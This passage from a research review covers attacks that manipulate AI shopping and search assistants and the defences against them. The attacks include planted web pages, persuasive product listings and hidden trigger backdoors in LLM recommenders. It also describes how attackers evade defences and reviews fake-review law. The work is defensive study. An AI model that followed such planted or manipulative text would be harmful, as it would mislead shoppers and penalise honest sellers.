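The 12-month limit more than doubles the contamination share while the campaign is recent, but a year after the campaign ends, the arranged reviews no longer affect the summary. The limit also discards 240 honest reviews, which matters most for products that sell slowly.

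### Reordering pages by who controls them

Luo and Chen tested a comparable rule for search assistants. They classified 63 websites by hand as editorial, commercial or user-generated, and treated all others as commercial. They then gave each model the same ten pages in a new order, with editorial pages first and user-generated pages last.

In 1,350 tests on the six downloadable models, reordering the pages lowered the share of tests in which the model was fooled from 50.4% to 42.1%. Every model improved, and Ministral improved most, by 17 percentage points. The reordering prevented 219 fake recommendations but caused 106 new ones. Models give the first page the most weight, and the reordering probably moved some altered pages up.

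The test may understate how well the rule works against real planted pages. FORGE alters whichever pages rank in the top three, and by Luo and Chen's classification only about a third of those were user-generated. The rule therefore left many altered pages near the top, including some on editorial sites where an outsider could not easily publish. It would probably work better against a seller who can write only on forums. But some sellers could move their claims to marketplace listings, which rank above forums under this rule.

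The reordering doesn't remove any product from the answer. However, it hurts honest businesses that people discuss mainly on forums, such as a restaurant that opened last month, because it ranks their pages lower along with the planted ones.

### Demoting text written to persuade a model

A detector can also examine how a seller's text is written. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied product listings written to persuade a language model. One attack added a story to the listing for a car hose, in which a customer tried several brands, criticised the rivals by name and said this hose was the best. The hose moved from tenth place to first.

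In SCI-Defense, a language model gives each listing a score from 0 to 1 for five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a guided story that ends in a verdict. In practice the highest of these scores, m, decides the outcome. If m is at least 0.65, the listing gets an overall score of at least:

0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65)

The system flags a listing when its overall score reaches 0.55. Because the model gives scores in tenths, a listing whose highest score is 0.7 normally passes with an overall 0.53, while one with 0.8 reaches 0.59 and is flagged. Two simpler checks look for garbled text and for listings described as suitable for every search. The system moves flagged products to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so that sellers can appeal.

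Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 attacks, 467 of which raised a product or web page into the top three. It blocked 449 of those 467 and flagged 1.2% of honest texts. The table compares it with two blunter defences on 240 attacks against Amazon listings.

| Defence | Attacked products in the top three | Honest listings altered or demoted | Honest listings pushed out of the top three |
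|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | | |
| Rewrite every listing in neutral language | 8% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Cut every description to 500 characters | 5% | 100% | 4.5% |
| SCI-Defense | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

A 1.2% false-positive rate is less reassuring when manipulation is rare. If 10 of every 1,000 listings are manipulated and the system catches 93% of them, it flags about 9 manipulated listings and 12 honest ones. More than half of the sellers it demotes would be innocent, so appeals would matter a great deal.

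SCI-Defense also does not check whether a claim is true. It caught 70% of rewrites with invented expert quotations, but only 3% of those with added statistics. It caught 1% of texts that listed as many uses for a product as possible, although such texts improved the product's rank in 18% of searches.

The detection rates may be somewhat inflated, because the same older model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the listings. A larger model from the same family gave similar judgments in a smaller test. TopCited.ai, one of the affiliations listed on the paper, already uses the system.

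### Training a ranker to resist rewritten pages

Some manipulated pages contain no false statements. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents GEO Defender, a defence against pages rewritten to attract citations without changing the facts. Part of it is a small ranking model that chooses which pages the assistant reads. The researchers trained this model on 36 examples, each with an original page, a rewritten version and another honest page on the same subject.

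For each page d, training changes the probability that the ranker puts it first. The change is:

r(d) = log(new probability / old probability)

Training raises r for both honest pages relative to the rewritten one. It also penalises any difference in r between the two honest pages, so that the ranker does not favour one over the other more than it did before.

In the test, one of the ten candidate pages had been rewritten, and the ranker passed five pages to the assistant. With GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell from 45% to 10%. The assistant's use of honest pages rose from 90% to 99% of its level when all ten candidates were honest.

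That last figure leaves out honest publishers who improve a page's structure and add real statistics, using the same methods as the attackers in this test. Li and colleagues write that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not in mechanism. An average page gets one of the five places half the time, so it would appear in 25% of answers even if the assistant used only half of the pages it read. Reducing a rewritten page to 10% may therefore make it appear in far fewer answers than its original text deserved. By comparison, SCI-Defense flagged only 1.7% of listings that Yu and colleagues had rewritten for style, such as making them easier to understand.

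### Telling a model to be sceptical

Adding a warning to the instructions takes almost no effort. Luo and Chen told models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands that lacked enough support from several independent sources, and to give such brands less weight or leave them out. With this warning, the models were fooled more often, by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

| Model | Fooled rate without the warning | With the warning |
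|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 28% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 53% |
| Average of the six downloadable models | 52% | 49% |

The increase averaged 24 points for the six closed models, which users can reach only through the companies' own services. It was largest for the products that models had judged accurately without the warning. Averaged over all 12 models, the fooled rate rose by 32 points for phones and computers but by only 6 for restaurants, where it was already high. The warning helped only in the skincare category.

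Luo and Chen's explanation is that, without the warning, a model can ignore an unfamiliar phone brand and recommend the main brands instead. The warning makes the model examine the unfamiliar brand, and its reasoning sometimes leads it to recommend that brand. They give the same explanation for their finding that models were fooled more often with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the warning, which calls for support from several sources. The invented brand had three. Luo and Chen counted how many of the ten pages mentioned each real brand that the models had recommended, and 49% of those recommendations were for brands mentioned on fewer than three pages. A model that followed the warning literally would therefore have had more reason to keep the invented brand than to keep about half of the real ones. An attacker who controls three pages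 can create the evidence that the warning calls for.

Both explanations may be right. Repeating the test with only one altered page would help separate them. The warning should then protect the model if the request for corroboration causes the harm, but should still raise the fooled rate if closer attention does. Removing the words about independent sources would be another useful comparison.

Li and colleagues tested a fixed warning with only one manipulated page. It lowered the attack's average success from 50% to 47%, with a small improvement for each of the five models. This fits the corroboration explanation, but it is weak evidence because the models, pages and wording were all different. With the warning, GPT-5.5 used the rewritten page in 36% of answers instead of 45%, but its use of honest pages also fell, from 90% to 72%. The warning seems to have made it less likely to use any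 page, whether honest or manipulated.

More specific guidance worked better. In the other part of GEO Defender, a language model compares answers that resisted the manipulation with answers that did not, and writes notes on how they differed. The notes describe signs of manipulation, honest pages that share those signs, and cases where the assistant should keep a source. The assistant receives them with every question and needs no retraining. With GPT-5.5, the notes alone reduced the use of rewritten pages to 10%, about as much as the ranker did, but also reduced the use of honest pages to 78%. With the notes and the ranker combined, the use of rewritten pages was 5% and the use of honest pages was 87%. Across all five models, the combination reduced the attack's success rate from 50% to 6%.

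### Removing recommendations from the answer

Luo and Chen also tried deleting suspicious brands after the model answered. Their prior filter keeps a brand only if the same model names it when asked for recommendations without web pages. On the six downloadable models, the filter removed the invented brand in about 95% of cases, but it also removed 68% of the real brands recommended. It would remove any business that opened after the model was trained, however good its reviews.

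Their agreement filter instead keeps a brand if enough of the ten pages mention it. The table shows the results for all 12 models at three thresholds.

| Pages that must mention the brand | Invented brand removed | Real brands removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |

The attack altered three pages, and the reported result uses a threshold of four. In real use, the number of altered pages would be unknown. If the attacker altered four, the filter would let the invented brand through and still remove 63% of the real ones. Raising the threshold to five would remove 74% of the real brands, and the attacker would need to alter only one more page to get past it.

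The loss is even harder to justify when few searches contain planted pages. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 searches do, and the model makes a fake recommendation in 43% of those. The agreement filter would remove about four fake recommendations. If each answer lists five brands and the filter is equally strict on clean pages, it would also remove around 3,150 real recommendations, or about 800 for each fake one.

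Shoppers lose less from the filter than sellers, because a shopper needs only one good recommendation. If each of five real brands independently had a 63% chance of being removed, all five would disappear about 10% of the time. A milder version could show poorly supported brands with a warning, but Luo and Chen did not test this.

### Cleaning product titles in recommenders

The hidden triggers that Ning and colleagues planted in a recommender work only if a product title contains them, so a shop can try to find and remove those titles. Their defence, P-Scanner, is a language model trained to recognise the triggers. Since the shop does not know the trigger, another model generates thousands of examples, which the researchers insert into film titles from Netflix. The two models then train against each other, with the scanner learning from its mistakes and the other model learning to write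 triggers that the scanner misses.

Ning and colleagues compared P-Scanner with seven existing defences. The table shows some results for the music data, with the trigger at the end of the title. The last column gives the recommender's accuracy when no title contains a trigger, after an attack that used odd characters.

| Defence | Attack success with odd characters | Attack success with a word | Accuracy without a trigger |
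|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| Instruction to watch for altered titles | 99% | 99% | 52% |
| Delete random characters from titles | 75% | 79% | 13% |
| Check whether changing a user's history changes the recommendation | 46% | 56% | 45% |
| Paraphrase every title | 5% | 43% | 30% |
| P-Scanner | 0% | 52% | 41% |

Telling the recommender to be careful also had no effect here, because it had learned during training to treat the trigger as a reason to recommend a product, not as something suspicious.

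P-Scanner almost completely stopped triggers made of odd characters in all three datasets. Word triggers still succeeded in 15% to 52% of tests, probably because an ordinary word does not look out of place in a title. Ning and colleagues write that P-Scanner maintains accuracy when no title is poisoned, but accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for music, 5 for films and 2 for games in the odd-character tests. The music test had only about 120 users, so part of the 9-point drop may be due to chance. The rest presumably occurred because the scanner removed honest titles.

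A scanner trained on film titles might make more mistakes in a shop. Film titles rarely contain model numbers, but vacuum cleaner titles often do, and the scanner could mistake these for triggers. Training it on the shop's own titles might reduce the problem.

Wang and colleagues describe another method, RewriteDetection, which splits a product's text into two parts and asks a language model whether someone used one to rewrite the text. This could catch item-text attacks, but, like detectors of machine-written reviews, it could also penalise honest people who use a chatbot.

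### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use attacks that were not designed to get past the defence. A seller who sees their listing drop to the bottom would probably change the text and try again.

Yu and colleagues tested a length limit as a simple defence. Their attack texts had a median of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest texts, so the limit caught 80% to 87% of the attacks while flagging 1.1% of honest texts. When the researchers shortened the attacks to the length of an honest description, the limit became useless and SCI-Defense had little effect. The shortened attacks put their product in the top three 17.5% to 19% of the time without a defence and 15% to 19% of the time with SCI-Defense.

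The length limit still helped, because the same attacks had succeeded 51% of the time at full length. A defence that attackers can evade may be worthwhile if evading it makes their attacks much weaker. With a looser threshold, SCI-Defense reduced the success rate of one shortened version from 17.5% to 5.4%, but flagged roughly twice as many honest texts.

Another attack mixed several persuasive devices, each too subtle to stand out. SCI-Defense caught 26% of these texts, but none of the six that rose into the top three. Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the scoring rules and keeps rewriting a listing until it passes, which they leave for future work.

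Researchers tested GEO Defender against seven rewriting methods, four of which they had left out of its training. It also resisted those four, though less consistently for two of them, which is good evidence that it did not just memorise its examples. But the developers of those methods were trying to attract citations, not to get past GEO Defender. Ning and colleagues trained P-Scanner against a model that was learning to fool it, but then tested it with fixed triggers. An attacker who could query the finished scanner might find words that it misses.

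An attacker can get around Luo and Chen's agreement filter without technical skill, by planting one more page. The certified methods in the previous section withstand any text on a limited number of pages, but they also fail if the attacker plants more than that.

### What a convincing evaluation would report

The success rates of these defences are not comparable because each study counts something different. Luo and Chen count answers that name an invented brand, Li and colleagues count answers that use a rewritten page, Yu and colleagues count products in the top three, and Ning and colleagues count products in first place. Wang and colleagues also find a lack of common standards across research on trustworthy recommenders. A fair comparison would test several defences on the same attacks, products and models.

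Yu and colleagues set sensible rules for such a test. They put attacked and honest texts through the same process and chose thresholds on separate data before the final test. An attack counted as blocked only if it would have succeeded without the defence, so the defence got no credit for attacks that would have failed anyway. They also reported how many honest listings lost their place. They departed from the plan once, by removing a component after seeing test results, but they disclosed this and published the results for both versions.

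Evaluations should also vary the number of planted pages, because a result for three altered pages doesn't reliably predict the result for four, as the agreement filter shows. They should give attackers a fixed number of attempts to revise their text after seeing whether it passed, and report how much each extra attempt helps.

Researchers should report the harm to honest sellers separately for newcomers and established brands. The prior filter removes 68% of real recommendations on average, but it removes every recommendation of a brand the model has never named. Even a defence that removes only 5% on average could remove almost every new business. Researchers should also test each defence on clean searches, because these are probably far more common than attacked ones.

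Counting lost recommendations does not show whether the advice got worse, because a real product can be a poor choice and several products may suit the same person. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) compared seven models' recommendations with products people had suggested in online replies to the same requests. The models named one of those products only 15% to 27% of the time, depending on the model and type of product. But when six models compared their own choice of car with one from the replies, they consistently preferred the one from the replies in only 2% to 6% of disagreements. A mismatch with the replies is therefore weak evidence of bad advice, although this does not prove that the advice was good, because the models were judging their own choices.

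A more direct method is to check whether a product meets the buyer's stated requirements. Hallak and colleagues checked 3,129 recommendations made in response to requests for cars with a particular transmission or drivetrain. They confirmed that 356 met the requirement and 34 did not. Most of the rest lacked enough information to judge, often because the answer did not identify the exact version of the car. A test of defences could avoid this problem by using products with known specifications and asking for a specific model each time. It could then measure how often shoppers got a suitable product with and without the defence, both when someone had planted false text and when no one had.

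## Legal duties when a summary repeats fake reviews

Suppose the seller of a cordless vacuum cleaner promises refunds for five-star reviews, and some of these reviews claim that the battery lasts two hours. The shop's language model repeats the claim in its summary. A search assistant run by another company then repeats the summary to someone who has never visited the shop. The seller has broken the law in the United States and the United Kingdom. The shop has fairly clear duties in the UK but not in the US, and the duties of the assistant's owner are the least settled.

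### The seller who buys the reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, set out the main American rules in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect that October. A business may not write, create or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. It also may not buy such a review of its own products if it knew or should have known that the review was false. The rule separately bans any payment that depends on the review being positive or negative.

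That separate ban matters for the refunded buyer who gave the vacuum cleaner five stars but would otherwise have given it four. According to FTC staff, exaggerating an opinion is not the same as misrepresenting an experience, so her review may not count as false. The seller still broke the rule by making the refund depend on five stars, but the buyer didn't, because these bans apply only to businesses.

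In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 added fake reviews to a list of practices that are always illegal. The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), therefore does not have to show that the reviews influenced anyone's decision, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains. The CMA's *Fake reviews* (2025), its guidance on the ban, includes an example almost identical to the Facebook refund scheme. The ban also covers brokers, and social media sites that knowingly let brokers advertise.

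The two countries treat some incentives differently.

| What the seller offers | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for a five-star review, undisclosed | Banned | Banned |
| Discount for any honest review, disclosed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Discount for any honest review, undisclosed | Not banned by the rule, but may break the FTC Act | Banned |
| Prize-draw entry for any honest review, undisclosed | Not banned by the rule, but may break the FTC Act | Unlikely to fall under the ban |

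The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews since 2022. It also bans shops from stating that their reviews come from real buyers unless they take reasonable steps to check. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in the version that took effect in October 2025, bans false commercial claims about customer reviews and bans organising false reviews for another business. Those provisions would probably cover a marketing firm that planted invented customer comments for a client, as in the March 2026 broadcast.

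The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) gives the maximum US penalty as $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each of the vacuum cleaner's 40 arranged reviews as a violation, the maximum would be about $2.1 million, but courts can set much lower amounts. To get any civil penalty, the FTC must show that the business actually knew its conduct was deceptive and broke the rule, or that the circumstances made this plain. That is a higher standard than "should have known". Misled buyers and honest competitors cannot sue under the rule. In the UK, the maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

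### The shop that writes the summary

The British Act covers "consumer review information", which it defines as information derived from, or influenced by, consumer reviews. A review summary fits that definition, and the CMA guidance lists "overall summaries" as an example. The guidance also includes AI-generated review summaries among the things a publisher should correct after finding fake reviews.

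The shop must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake reviews and any misleading information based on them, so a false summary does not automatically make it liable. The CMA expects it to assess the risk, look for fakes, investigate suspicious reviews and regularly check whether its methods work. Under the CMA's guidance, a shop misleads its customers if it removes fakes but does not promptly update the star rating. The same reasoning should apply to a stored summary that still praises the two-hour battery after the shop has deleted the reviews behind it.

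A publisher that allows incentivised reviews must make clear which ones are incentivised, but a summary merges them with the rest and the label is lost. FTC staff describe a similar problem with star ratings. If employees' reviews noticeably raise a product's average, the business may be deceiving shoppers even if every employee disclosed the connection, because some shoppers see only the average.

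American law is less clear about the shop's own liability. The FTC's rule exempts businesses that merely host reviews and does not require them to screen those reviews. Amazon had asked the FTC to define hosting to include organising reviews and combining them into star ratings. The FTC adopted a narrower definition, limited to providing the technology that lets people see or hear reviews consumers have submitted. But it confirmed that a shop can calculate an average rating and keep the exemption. Like an average rating, a summary condenses reviews, but it consists of new sentences that no consumer submitted.

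Even without the exemption, the shop would be liable only if the summary broke one of the rule's specific bans. The ban most likely to apply covers false testimonials about products that a business sells, including products in an online marketplace. A testimonial is an advertising message that people are likely to take as a customer's view. "Customers praise the two-hour battery" might count as one if it appeared next to a button for buying the vacuum cleaner. The FTC would then have to show that the shop knew or should have known that the claim misrepresented customers' experiences. This would be easier if the shop had already removed the reviews that made the claim.

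The FTC could also use the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices. In its comments on the draft rule, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports pointed out that this ban does not require proof of knowledge or intent.

### The assistant that repeats it

In the UK, publishing a review, or information based on one, means making it available in any way, and the CMA's list of publishers includes search services. A company whose assistant repeats the shop's summary is therefore probably a publisher too. The CMA calls a business that displays another site's reviews or ratings a "second-party publisher". Such a business may rely on the other site's checks only if it has examined them and found reasonable grounds for confidence in them. Otherwise it may have to do more itself.

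This guidance fits a company that copies its rating from one review site better than an assistant that reads thousands of sites, because the assistant's owner cannot examine each site's policies by hand or see the reviewers' accounts or purchases. Under the guidance, a lack of resources is no excuse for doing nothing, but it does not explain what would be proportionate for an assistant. In a statement on the British launch of Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, the CMA (2026) confirmed that ordinary consumer law applies to such agents. The assistant's owner therefore has legal duties, but it is still unclear how much checking they involve.

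The FTC's rule seems to apply to the company that owns the assistant only in unusual cases. The company did not buy the reviews, it does not sell the vacuum cleaner, and an ordinary answer to a question is not an advertisement. The answer would look more like an advertisement if the company earned a commission on the sale. The FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices would still apply if the company itself misled people, for instance by claiming that it had verified reviews it never checked.

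### Should the summariser be liable?

One argument for holding the shop responsible is that its own model writes the summary, selecting which claims to repeat and how to word them. Shoppers may trust the result more than a stranger's review. The shop can also check purchase records and links between accounts, which neither shoppers nor the assistant's owner can see. It may have a financial reason not to check closely, because fake praise can increase sales. Osborne reports that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews on its site, but the bureau has made no finding.

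The main argument against liability is that the summary accurately reports what the reviews say, even if the reviews are false. The shop may have had no way to identify the refunded buyers. If it were liable anyway, it might delete honest reviews that look suspicious or stop publishing summaries. Trade groups similarly warned that the risk of penalties under the FTC's rule would make businesses limit the reviews they allow. The CMA acknowledges that deleting a genuine complaint may mislead people as much as publishing fake praise.

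American companies can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a defence. It broadly protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. A shop could argue that its summary only condenses what customers wrote. This argument is stronger for a claim that appears in the reviews than for one the model added. In its discussion of the rule, the FTC says Section 230 does not cover testimonials a business uses to advertise its products, because they are advertising rather than third-party content.

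A duty to take reasonable steps resolves most of the objections. The shop would not be penalized for missing a well-hidden refund, but it could be penalized for leaving a summary unchanged after deleting the reviews it was based on. The assistant's owner might only have to correct false claims that someone reports and not present unverified reviews as verified.

### Enforcement so far

The FTC sent its warning letters in December 2025 to companies it had reason to believe were breaking the rule. It told them to stop and to reply within five business days with a plan for complying. It also warned that further violations could lead to a federal lawsuit, though the letters were not formal findings.

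The CMA began with the largest platforms. Google agreed in January 2025 to improve how it deals with fake reviews, and Amazon made similar commitments that June. The CMA then checked more than 100 review publishers and wrote to 54 firms, 90% of which made changes, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). In March 2026, it opened investigations into five companies, as Reuters' *UK regulator investigates five companies for fake reviews and misleading ratings* (2026) describes:

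- **Autotrader and Feefo.** Feefo moderates reviews for Autotrader, a car marketplace. The CMA is examining whether some one-star reviews stayed off the site and out of its star ratings.
- **Just Eat.** The food delivery company's rating system may have inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers.
- **Pasta Evangelists.** The meal-kit company may have offered discounts for five-star reviews. LBC's *Just Eat and Autotrader among five firms under investigation over online reviews* adds that the reviews allegedly did not disclose the discounts.
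- **Dignity.** The funeral company may have asked its staff to write positive reviews of its services.

None of the allegations concerns an AI summary. The Just Eat case is the closest because the suspected fault is in how the company turns reviews into a score, not in the reviews themselves. A ruling against Just Eat would suggest that a platform can be liable for misrepresenting genuine reviews, as a summary does when it makes them sound more positive. The Autotrader case could show how the CMA divides responsibility between a company that moderates reviews and one that displays them.

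The CMA had reached no conclusions when it announced these investigations. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines between April and mid-October 2026. These totals cover its consumer cases in general, and its other investigations involve companies such as airlines and car park operators, so the totals don't show that it fined anyone for fake reviews.

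### Public warnings about fake reviews

Besides imposing fines, regulators can encourage platforms to warn shoppers. The CMA lists prominent warnings on a business's page as a sanction publishers may use, and Osborne wants Canada to consider requiring them. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, by Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, studies the alerts that Yelp displays for 90 days after it catches a business manipulating reviews. Yelp also excludes the manipulated reviews from the business's average rating.

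The researchers collected 749,514 reviews of 4,963 businesses that received alerts between 2012 and 2023. They compared these businesses with about 150,000 others, using the model:

y_it = β_q + γR_it + λ_i + τ_t + ε_it

Here y_it is the rating of business i at time t, and β_q is the difference in rating associated with being q quarters before or after an alert. R_it is the business's average rating up to then. λ_i accounts for lasting differences between businesses, τ_t accounts for changes over time across the site, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The table gives β_q in stars. Yelp issues one kind of alert for suspicious patterns, such as many reviews from one internet address, and another when it catches someone offering payment.

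| Time relative to the alert | All businesses | Suspicious patterns | Offers of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 quarters before | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| 4 quarters before | +0.18 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| 2 quarters before | +0.32 | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| While the alert is shown | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 4 quarters after | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

Ratings started to rise almost four years before the average alert, so Yelp's warnings came late. The rise disappeared after Yelp posted the alert and did not return over the next three years. Watson and colleagues credit the alerts, but ratings could also have fallen because Yelp set the fake reviews aside at the same time, or because businesses that had just been caught stopped buying them. Businesses whose fake reviews Yelp removed without an alert would be a better comparison group. The researchers also do not know how Yelp chose which businesses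 to warn people about.

An experiment with 303 people isolates the alert's effect more clearly. Everyone saw the same Yelp page for a café, but a randomly chosen group first saw an alert about paid reviews. The alert lowered people's interest in the café from 4.84 to 4.26 on a seven-point scale. It raised their opinion of Yelp's integrity from 4.48 to 5.17, although the questions were close to leading because they asked whether Yelp deserved praise for protecting consumers. In further tests, people who reviewed a business with an alert later wrote better reviews of other businesses.

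The alert also reduced the share of people who read any of the café's reviews from 78% to 65%. If people who skip the reviews rely on an AI summary instead, the warning is even more important in the summary than in the reviews. But Amazon removes fake reviews without alerting shoppers, according to Watson and colleagues, so its summaries have no alert to include. Yelp and TripAdvisor put their alerts on the business's page, but a model given only the text of the reviews would not receive them, and someone who asks a search assistant may never visit the page.

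Neither the FTC's rule nor the CMA's guidance requires a summary to carry an alert. A platform could add one automatically, since it already knows which businesses it has caught with fake reviews. Researchers could test the alert's effect by repeating the café experiment with an AI summary in place of the reviews. They could compare showing the alert beside the summary, showing it only on the café's page, and not showing it at all.
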